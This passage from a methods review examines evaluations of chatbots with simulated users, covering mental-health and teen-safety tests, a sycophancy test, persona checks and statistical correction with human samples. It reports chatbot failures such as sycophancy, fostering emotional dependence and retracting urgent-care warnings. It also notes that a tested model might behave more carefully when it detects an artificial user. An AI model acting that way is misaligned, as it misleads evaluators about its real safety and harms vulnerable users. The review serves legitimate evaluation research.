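In several evaluations of medical and mental-health chatbots, clinicians chose or checked the personas. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, and *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) expanded it. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated users aged 13 to 17 who talk to chatbots about their mental health. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots that have to recognise when a user needs urgent care. The chatbots screen people for a breathing programme in India, answer questions about children's hearing in South Africa and coach women with diabetes in Kenya.

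| Evaluation | Personas or scenarios | Simulated conversations | Check on the simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues, 2025 | 10 personas by clinicians | 50 per chatbot | 15 clinicians rated realism |
| Belli and colleagues, 2026 | 100 personas, with risk levels set by clinicians | 200 per chatbot | Clinicians reviewed the personas |
| Mock and colleagues | 106 scenarios by clinicians, in 983 versions | 32,555 with 18 chatbots | Four clinicians rated 10 conversations to choose a simulator |
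| Mittal and colleagues | 5 personas in South Africa, 10 in Kenya, 43 scenarios in India | Over 5,000 turns | Local experts compared them with samples of real conversations |

For the larger version of VERA-MH, clinicians set 30% of personas at high risk of suicide, 30% at medium risk, 30% at low risk and 10% at no risk. Within each level, the researchers assigned traits such as age, social isolation and financial stress randomly and independently. This suits a search because it covers many kinds of user, but it has the same fault as the independent tables described earlier. Isolation is about as common among personas at no risk as among those at high risk, which is probably not true of real people.

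The risk levels are also far from those of ordinary users. Belli and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, which is under 0.2% of the more than 700 million weekly users it had at around that time. The two definitions of risk differ, but no plausible definition would put 90% of users at risk. To estimate a rate for all users from the test's results, an evaluator would need the real share of users at each risk level.

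VERA-MH leaves out race and doesn't tell the simulator the persona's name, because the researchers feared that the simulator would act out stereotypes. The evidence on caricature supports that decision. But without race in the personas, the test can't show whether a chatbot treats suicidal users of different races differently.

#### What clinicians' ratings of realism can show

In the first version of VERA-MH, the 15 clinicians gave the simulated users an average realism rating of 4.1 out of 5. The team had already revised these users because an earlier version seemed too direct and forthcoming. That revision may have been a mistake, since both papers note that people are usually more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist, and clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy. By 2026, Belli and colleagues were warning against drawing conclusions from such ratings because it is unclear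 what a realistic conversation should look like.

They have better evidence for their judge. In the 2025 test, the judge agreed with clinicians on only 41% of ratings of how well the chatbot asked about suicide risk, and on 60% of ratings of how supportive the chatbot was. After they split the scoring guide into a sequence of narrow questions, agreement between the judge and clinicians reached at least 0.77 on a measure that corrects for chance, the same as among the clinicians themselves. Even with a reliable judge, the test can mislead if the simulated users say things real users would not.

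SAFE-Teen's check of its simulated teenagers was small. Four clinicians rated 10 conversations without knowing which of two models had played the teenager. They gave the top rating to GPT-5.6 Terra in 7 of 12 assessments and to GPT-5.4 Mini in 4, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians also rated realism in another part of the study, which used 30 conversations to test the judge. But no teenagers checked the messages, and the teenagers clinicians see may write differently from those who confide only in a chatbot.

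Mittal and colleagues had a better basis for comparison because the chatbots already had users. The local experts who ran the chatbots examined samples of past conversations and asked for changes until the simulated conversations seemed representative. The scenarios therefore include people who mix Hindi and English, or who know their pills only by colour and shape. This is the most convincing of the checks, but it still relied on the experts' judgement. An expert may recognise every simulated user as a familiar type without knowing how common each type is.

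#### Failures found and failure rates reported

The search in *SIM-UT* found that chatbots recognised an emergency, then withdrew the warning when the user played down the symptoms without adding new facts. One agreed that bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy was usually not a problem if it was light and stopped quickly. In Kenya, the warning initially stayed in place in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After changes to the prompts and the software around the model, it stayed in place in all 9.

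Those conversations are alarming even without weights. The scores from successive rounds are harder to interpret. The researchers added scenarios in response to failures, so the Kenyan set grew from 15 to 55 while they were also repairing the chatbots. In the first three Kenyan rounds, all the simulated users shared one WhatsApp contact, and the chatbot's memory carried over from one user to the next. It once addressed a farmer as the new mother from the previous scenario. Anyone testing a chatbot with memory should clear that memory before each new persona.

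Mock and colleagues report an overall failure rate of 43.3%, which fell to 24.9% when a system prompt identified the user as a teenager and included safety instructions. Neither figure estimates how often chatbots fail real teenagers, because the scenarios focus on situations where a chatbot could do harm and the counting rule raises the rate further. Each scenario branches into versions in which the teenager behaves differently, for example by accepting or declining an offer of help, and a chatbot that fails a criterion in any version fails it for the whole scenario.

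If a chatbot failed 5% of the time in each of nine independent versions, this rule would give a failure rate of 37% (1 − 0.95^9). The real versions share much of their text, so the inflation should be smaller. It still seems large, because without the added prompt, failure rates were only 19.9% in the matched conversations where the teenager accepted help and 23.7% in those where the teenager declined it.

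The differences between versions are more informative than the overall rate, because the scenario and the earlier messages stay the same. Without the added prompt, the failure rate for encouraging emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points when the teenager declined outside help. The failure rate for diagnosing mental health conditions rose by 11.8 points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. An evaluator who knew how often real teenagers decline help or push back could use these results to estimate a failure rate, if the simulated teenagers do these things realistically.

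### When changing the simulator changes nothing

Evaluators sometimes repeat a test with a different simulator to see whether the results depend on the simulator. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them against the evidence. The simulator plays a user who presses for a favourable answer over five messages. The tested model fails on sycophancy if it gives way without good reason or praises the user too much. It fails on what the researchers call calibrated validation if it ignores or distorts the user's feelings, or overrides the user's choices.

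The table shows failure rates for three tested models, with 100 scenarios for each measure.

| Measure and tested model | DeepSeek V4 Flash as user | Gemma 4 26B as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| Sycophancy, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| Sycophancy, GLM 5.3 | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| Validation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17% | 25% | 42% |
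| Validation, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| Validation, GLM 5.3 | 10% | 12% | 31% |

The sycophancy rates hardly depend on the simulator, but the validation failures rise steeply from left to right. The researchers examined some of the conversations and found that GPT-6 Astra had raised the emotional stakes and kept returning to the user's feelings, which made a cold reply a clearer failure. Changing the simulator does not change the order of the three models on either measure.

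For validation, at least one simulator must be off by more than 10 points, because the rates for GLM 5.3 are 21 points apart. Agreement on sycophancy doesn't show that any of the simulators is right, however. Write simulator k's result as

s(k) = m + b + d(k)

where m is the true failure rate with real users, b is an error that all the simulators share, and d(k) is the simulator's own error. Comparing simulators reveals differences in d(k) but nothing about b. If b is 15 points, the simulators can agree perfectly and all be 15 points too high.

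The simulators in FIGS probably share some errors. They all followed the same written plan, which sets out the user's arguments and pressure for each message, and they always sent five messages. Only 6% of the sycophancy failures the judge quoted came in the tested model's first reply, and more than half came in the last two. The judge quoted the clearest failure, which isn't always the earliest, but real users who gave up after one or two replies would presumably still see fewer failures.

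The choice of scenarios also raises the rates. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidate scenarios for each slot in the test and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, kept that one. If DeepSeek failed on 25% of candidates, it would fail on 1 − 0.75², or 44%, of the selected scenarios, as long as its failures are reproducible. The sycophancy rates of 26% to 64% they report for eight models under an ordinary prompt therefore come from a deliberately difficult test.

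They call their validation failure rates "arguably conservative" because stronger simulators exposed more failures than the one they normally use. This reasoning assumes that stronger simulators behave more like people, but in the customer-service tests a simulator's general ability predicted its realism poorly. GPT-6 Astra may be better than most real users at provoking failures.

### Checks that a simulator plays its persona

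A simulator that ignores its persona can't represent any particular kind of user, so some evaluators check whether its conversations fit the persona. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for simulated patients used to test and train therapy chatbots. An annotator read 40 conversations and matched each to one of 10 patient profiles. All 40 matches were correct, whereas random guessing would have got about four right.

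Checking whether simulated patients can be matched to their profiles rules out a simulator that plays every patient alike, but a caricature would also pass, probably more easily than a realistic portrayal. If a profile describes a man who fears that his colleagues will find him incompetent, a simulator that mentions the fear in every message is easy to match to it. A real patient with that fear might spend half the session talking about his landlord.

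Conversations with real patients would provide a baseline. If an annotator could match only 70% of them to the right case notes, a 100% match rate for simulated patients would be a sign that the simulation exaggerates. Huang and colleagues made no such comparison in this check, though they note that clinicians had judged the simulation method realistic in earlier work.

Other evaluators ask people to rate adherence to the persona. In *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), people scored each interaction from 1 to 5 for consistency with the persona's description. Scores were high for surveys, chatbots and websites, and tended to be lower where the persona had to show professional knowledge or stick to personal constraints over several turns. But if the simulator plays a stereotype of such a person, raters who hold the same stereotype would give the conversation a 5. Liu and colleagues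 leave the comparison with real users to future work.

Their choice of personas illustrates a separate problem. For each application, they picked the 50 NVIDIA personas whose descriptions were most similar to the application's description. The simulated users of a beauty-product chatbot therefore included groups of nail professionals and salon owners, who rated it lower than personas with everyday needs did. Even if every persona was faithful to its description, the average rating would be wrong for a chatbot whose real users are mostly ordinary shoppers.

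An evaluator can also check whether a persona's attributes affect the results as expected. In FIGS, low-severity users are supposed to accept correction, while high-severity users have more at stake and press repeatedly. The average sycophancy rate was 46.5% at low severity, 46.7% at medium and 48.6% at high. Either users' persistence has little effect on the tested models' sycophancy, or the simulated users were about equally persistent at every level. Counting how often they pushed back at each level would distinguish between these explanations.

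### When the tested model notices an artificial user

Even a simulator that follows its persona well may be recognisable as artificial, for example because its messages are unusually tidy or its crisis unfolds too predictably. A tested model that detects this may behave more carefully than it would with a person, and the test would then understate its failure rate. If this effect differs between models, the model best at recognising a test could look the safest. An evaluator can ask the tested model whether a user seems artificial, but its answer is only indirect evidence. Comparing the model's failure rates on real and simulated messages with the same content is more informative.

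## Combining simulated results with human data

Evaluators who have some results from real users can use them to check a simulation and, with fairly simple statistics, correct it. The checks they need depend on the claim, because a simulated sample can be good enough for one use but misleading for another.

### Matching the check to the use

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, match three kinds of validity to three uses. Predictive validity is agreement between a person's real answer and the answer simulated from that person's profile, which matters for filling in missing answers. Distributional validity is agreement between the distributions of real and simulated answers in average, spread and shape, which matters for studying how varied opinions are. Substantive validity means that an analysis gives the same result on simulated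 answers as on real ones, which is needed for comparing groups.

The researchers gave four language models the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 European Union survey about AI and had the models answer the survey's questions. For comparison, they trained conventional prediction models on some of the real answers and used them to predict the rest. The most accurate of these was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The table shows results for general attitudes to AI among 10,935 people. A spread of 1 would match the spread of the real answers.

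| | Correlation with the person's real answer | Spread of all answers | Spread between education groups | Correlation of country averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | 1.33 | 3.36 | 0.58 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.90 | not compared |

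No simulator did best on everything. GPT-4.1 mini came closest to the real variety of answers but nearly doubled the differences between education groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got those differences about right but produced only half the variety. All four simulators put the education groups in nearly the right order, so checking only the order would have missed that Grok exaggerated the differences between them threefold.

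The random forest's predictions varied the least, although it predicted individuals best. A best guess for each person leaves out variation that the profile can't explain, so low variety doesn't by itself show that a simulator represents people poorly. The simulators did worse on questions about specific workplace uses of AI, such as monitoring staff. On these questions, all four gave answers less favourable to AI than the real respondents did, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale.

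*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung et al., 2026) divides validation more finely, into eleven tests. It uses 20 sources of human data and nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Kind of validity | Tests |
|---|---|
| Internal | Repeated questions; logically linked questions; paraphrased questions; changes to the survey, such as the order of options |
| Construct | Links between items on one scale; links to independent measures, such as numeracy; separation of different traits |
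| External | Distribution of answers; accuracy for groups and individuals; effects of experiments; underlying structure of a questionnaire |

This benchmark uses "internal" and "external" differently from the audits of attribute tables. Here, internal validity concerns how a respondent answers, judged against human behaviour rather than perfect consistency. When a personality survey repeated an item, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 99% for Gemma 4 and 54% for Qwen3.8. When researchers paraphrased questions about values, people answered consistently about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time.

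Every model also left out answer options that people had chosen in a British survey. On one question about immigration, people used all eleven points of the scale, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only points 6 to 10. In an experiment on how an argument's source changes its rating, the average human effect was 0.52 points out of 10. The models' average errors ranged from 0.23 to 1.10 points, so for several models the error was as large as the effect.

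Two simple baselines help interpret such scores. One draws each answer separately from the real distribution for that question, and the other uses a copula to preserve the links between answers. Both closely matched the real distribution of answers to each question in a personality dataset, but the average error in the correlations between traits was 0.170 for the separate draws and 0.040 for the copula. A simulator can therefore pass a test of answer distributions without preserving any relationship between answers, just as a raked table can match every margin and still have the wrong joint distribution.

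Chidichimo and colleagues set no general pass mark, and they could not give a score for some groups. In one of their datasets, only one of 400 combinations of question and group had enough human answers for a comparison, and in another, none did.

### From informal checks to a correction

Researchers often show that simulated and human results agree in one study, then rely on simulation alone in a similar one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this heuristic validation and argues that it can't rule out systematic errors in the new study. It cites a simulated replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

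High accuracy does not guarantee valid estimates either. In another test they cite, a language model's labels were 90% accurate, yet a regression based on those labels had a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to the variable under study, for example if a simulator rates women slightly too high and men slightly too low.

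Hullman and colleagues accept informal checks for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiment to run with people. To support a conclusion, they recommend statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to estimate and remove the simulator's bias. The evaluator needs many simulated results and a smaller set of pairs, each with a human score h and a simulated score s for the same case. In its simplest form, the estimate is

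estimate = average of s over all N simulated users + average of (h − s) over the n pairs

This is the basic version of prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining predictions with real measurements. Suppose a chatbot fails with 12% of 10,000 simulated users, 18% of 200 real users, and 13% of those real users' simulated counterparts. The estimate is 12 + (18 − 13), or 17%. This is lower than the 18% from the real users alone because the chatbot failed slightly more often with their counterparts than with simulated users in general, which suggests that the 200 included a few too many difficult cases.

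The simulator may be biased because its average enters the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the expected scores are E(h) for people and E(s) for the simulator, the expected estimate is

E(s) + E(h) − E(s) = E(h)

Wei and Zhu (2026) give this proof in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* and extend the method to weighted surveys. The result is right on average over many possible samples, but, as Hullman and colleagues stress, no method can guarantee that it is right for a single sample.

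The proof assumes that the pairs and the large simulated set represent the same population. If they don't, the correction removes the behaviour error but leaves a composition error. In the example used earlier to separate these two errors, the simulated total was 12.6%, partly because the personas included too few people from group B. In a representative set of pairs, people fail 14.0% of the time and their simulated counterparts 13.2%, so the corrected total is 12.6 + 0.8, or 13.4%. To reach the true 14%, the evaluator also has to correct the personas' weights.

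The human sample must also represent the target population. If all participants are paid crowdworkers, the corrected result describes crowdworkers. Weights can fix this if the evaluator knows how likely each kind of person was to take part. For convenience samples, Hullman and colleagues point to doubly robust methods, which work if either the model of who takes part or the model of how people respond is correct.

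Finally, the evaluator must not have used data from the paired people to train the simulator or tune its prompt. A simulator fitted to those 200 people would match them unusually well, so the correction would be too small for everyone else.

### How many people a simulation is worth

A more flexible version multiplies every simulated score by a weight λ:

estimate = λ · (average of s over N) + average of (h − λs) over n

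Any fixed λ gives a valid estimate, and λ = 0 ignores the simulation. If N is very large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs, and the variance of the estimate is

[Var(h) − 2λ · Cov(h, s) + λ² · Var(s)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(h, s) / Var(s), where it equals Var(h) · (1 − r²) / n. Here r is the correlation between paired human and simulated scores. The n people therefore give the precision of

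n / (1 − r²)

people without a simulation, which is called the effective sample size. The table shows it for 200 people, assuming for the last column that human and simulated scores vary equally.

| Correlation r | Best weight | Full weight (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 202 | 111 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 500 |

The evaluator would do better to discard the simulation if it is given full weight and the correlation is below 0.5. The estimate is still right on average, but the simulator's noise in the 200 pairs outweighs the information it adds. The number of simulated users matters less. Reducing it from unlimited to 2,000 lowers the best figure for r = 0.8 from 556 to about 478.

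Most gains so far have been small. Wei and Zhu estimated averages for 83 outcomes in two US surveys, using census data as the large dataset. Conventional prediction models raised the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models raised it by less. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. This implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions.

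For many questions, the simulation adds nothing. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found that the best weight on the simulated responses was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in another.

Only the correlation between simulated and human answers matters here, so a simulator can be badly wrong in other ways and still help. In the European survey, Grok's answers varied far too much, but their correlation of 0.37 with human answers would make a sample of 200 people about as informative as one of 232. Claude's answers varied too little and would raise the figure only slightly more, to 239.

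Conversely, accurate averages don't guarantee a useful correlation. Suppose group A has 80% of users and a 10% failure rate, group B has the rest and a 30% failure rate, and a simulator reproduces both rates exactly. If chance alone determines who fails within each group, the correlation between paired results is only about 0.05, and adding the simulated results to data from 200 people gives the precision of about 201 people. Running each simulated user many times and averaging the results removes chance from the simulated results, but this raises the equivalent sample size only to about 211. The gain would be larger in a test that mixes easy and hard tasks, as long as each person and their simulated counterpart do the same task, because the task would then predict much of the result.

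### Limiting the number of simulated answers

Sometimes an evaluator has no human results for a new question but has them for many similar ones. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use the similar questions to decide how many simulated answers to the new one an evaluator can safely use. As simulated answers are added, the confidence interval keeps shrinking around the simulator's average, which may be wrong. In their illustration, the true share is 40% and the simulator's is 60%. With about 18 or more simulated answers, the interval no longer contains the true share.

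For each old question, the method calculates a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers and checks whether it contains the human average. It repeats this for every k, then picks the largest k for which the share of misses is below a limit at that k and all smaller ones. For 95% intervals, the limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human averages are themselves estimates. An interval that misses the true value also misses the human average at least about half the time, so the true miss rate could be up to twice the observed one.

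The intervals are also widened to allow for the simulator's bias. Dividing the chosen k by the widening factor gives the number of people the simulator is worth. On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' mistakes as well as their successes, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer.

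On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and a sample of 20 has one of about 22 points. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so the test results may not hold for current simulators.

The guarantee holds on average over questions from the same pool, not for each question or group. It is also fairly loose. With 231 old questions, as in the opinion test, the proof guarantees only about 86% coverage for a nominal 95% interval, though coverage in the experiments was close to the target. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) extends the approach to small human samples and provides a method for choosing both how many simulated answers to add and how much weight to give them.

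### Dividing a fixed number of human answers

Human answers can also improve the simulator itself, for example through fine-tuning, which is further training on those answers. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with rectification, their term for the correction described above. They estimated Americans' average daily calorie intake and average answers to two Pew questions, using answers from 100 people for each correction. The table shows averages over the three questions, with errors as percentages of the true value.

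| How the answers were simulated | Error without correction | Error with correction, best weight | Change in effective sample size, full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographics | 55.6% | 4.3% | −32% |
| Prompt with a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | −36% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier answers to the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | −37% |
| Fine-tuning on other opinion surveys | 86.2% | 3.5% | −43% |

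Giving the simulated results full weight made the estimates worse, as the formula predicts for weak simulators. With the best weight, the effective sample size rose by 1% to 7% on average, and by 14% at most. The best weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3. Correction greatly reduced the errors, but nearly all of the improvement came from the data on the 100 people, which would have given almost as precise an estimate without any simulation.

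Krsteski and colleagues then divided a budget of 1,000 human answers on diet between fine-tuning and correction. As explained above, no answer could serve both purposes. The error was lowest when they used 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using 800 for fine-tuning gave the largest gain in effective sample size, but also a larger error and much more uncertainty. The researchers recommend using most human answers for correction unless the aim is a better simulator for later use.

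They also checked how a single correction for the whole population affected the error in particular groups. The error fell in six of seven groups (for men, from 13.9% to 8.7%) but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

### Correcting each group in a conversation test

In a survey, a pair is a real person's answer and a simulated answer to the same question. In a conversation test, it is two whole conversations with the same tested model about the same task, one held by a real person and the other by a simulator playing a persona with that person's attributes. The evaluator compares the final scores because the conversations soon diverge and their messages can no longer be matched.

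The paired personas may contain only the kinds of information that the evaluator also has for the large simulated set. The detailed profiles in the earlier tutoring study would break this rule because GPT-4o extracted them from the same conversations it then imitated. They would make the simulator more accurate in the pairs than elsewhere, so the correction would remove a different bias from the one in the large set. If a language model scores both conversations in a pair too leniently, the correction preserves that leniency because the score for the human conversation also contains it. People should score at least some of the human conversations so that the evaluator can also estimate the judge's error.

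Unlike outcome calibration error, the correction uses the direction as well as the size of the difference between real and simulated results. Applying it to each group separately matters because a pooled correction adds the same amount to everyone, which is 0.8 points in the two-group example with the true weights.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure rate | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20 points | 14.0% |
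| Simulated | 12.0% | 18.0% | 6 points | 13.2% |
| After pooled correction | 12.8% | 18.8% | 6 points | 14.0% |
| After separate corrections | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20 points | 14.0% |

The pooled correction makes the total exactly right, moves group A further from the truth and leaves the gap unchanged. Separate corrections fix all of these, but each group then needs enough people of its own. For a failure rate p and a 95% margin of error of d, the number is roughly

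n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) · (1 − r²) / d²

The table applies this to a margin of 5 percentage points, with the best weight and very many simulations.

| Estimate | People alone | With r = 0.3 | With r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of 10% | 139 | 126 | 50 |
| Failure rate of 30% | 323 | 294 | 117 |
| Gap between the two, people per group | 461 | 420 | 166 |

The r in this formula is the correlation within the group, which may be much lower than the correlation over all users. In the example of the simulator with accurate group averages, the correlation came entirely from differences between groups. It was zero within each group, so the simulation would not reduce the number of human participants needed.

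With few people per group, an estimate of the best weight is also unreliable. The evaluator can estimate one weight from all groups combined and still calculate a separate correction for each group, because a wrong weight reduces precision but does not bias the result in large samples. For rare failures, the formula is too optimistic. If a model fails 1% of a group's users, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 50 of them will include no failures. If their simulated counterparts show none either, the correction will be zero, whatever the simulator's bias.

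An evaluator with a fixed budget can recruit different numbers of people from each group. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show how to divide human answers among survey questions: each question should get a number proportional to the square root of the variance left after correction, adjusted for the question's importance and cost. In simulations with two real surveys, this reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% compared with using equal numbers of human answers per question and no simulated answers. About 68% of the improvement in the first survey and 86% in the second came from moving people between questions, and the rest came from the simulated answers.

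The same rule works for groups. In the example, with 600 people and no simulator, the most precise way to estimate the gap is to sample about 237 people from group A and 363 from group B, because results vary more in B. If the simulator predicts individual results well in group A (r = 0.8) but not at all in group B, the best split becomes 169 and 431. For estimating the total without a simulator, the best split is 434 from A and 166 from B, because A has four times as many users. A sample designed to estimate the total may therefore be poor for comparing groups.

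Before the test, the evaluator doesn't know how much variance the correction will leave. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predict it from earlier surveys, and for a new group a small pilot could provide a rough figure. A poor guess wastes some of the budget but doesn't invalidate the estimate. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum sample size, because the size needed depends on the group, the weights and how much the outcome varies.

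Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough people to estimate the bias still needs the simulation. At r = 0.3, the simulation would reduce the number of people needed per group in the comparison above from 461 to 420. That may be worthwhile if a clinic has to recruit each participant from its patients, but it is hardly worthwhile if an online panel can supply the other 41 people per group in an afternoon.
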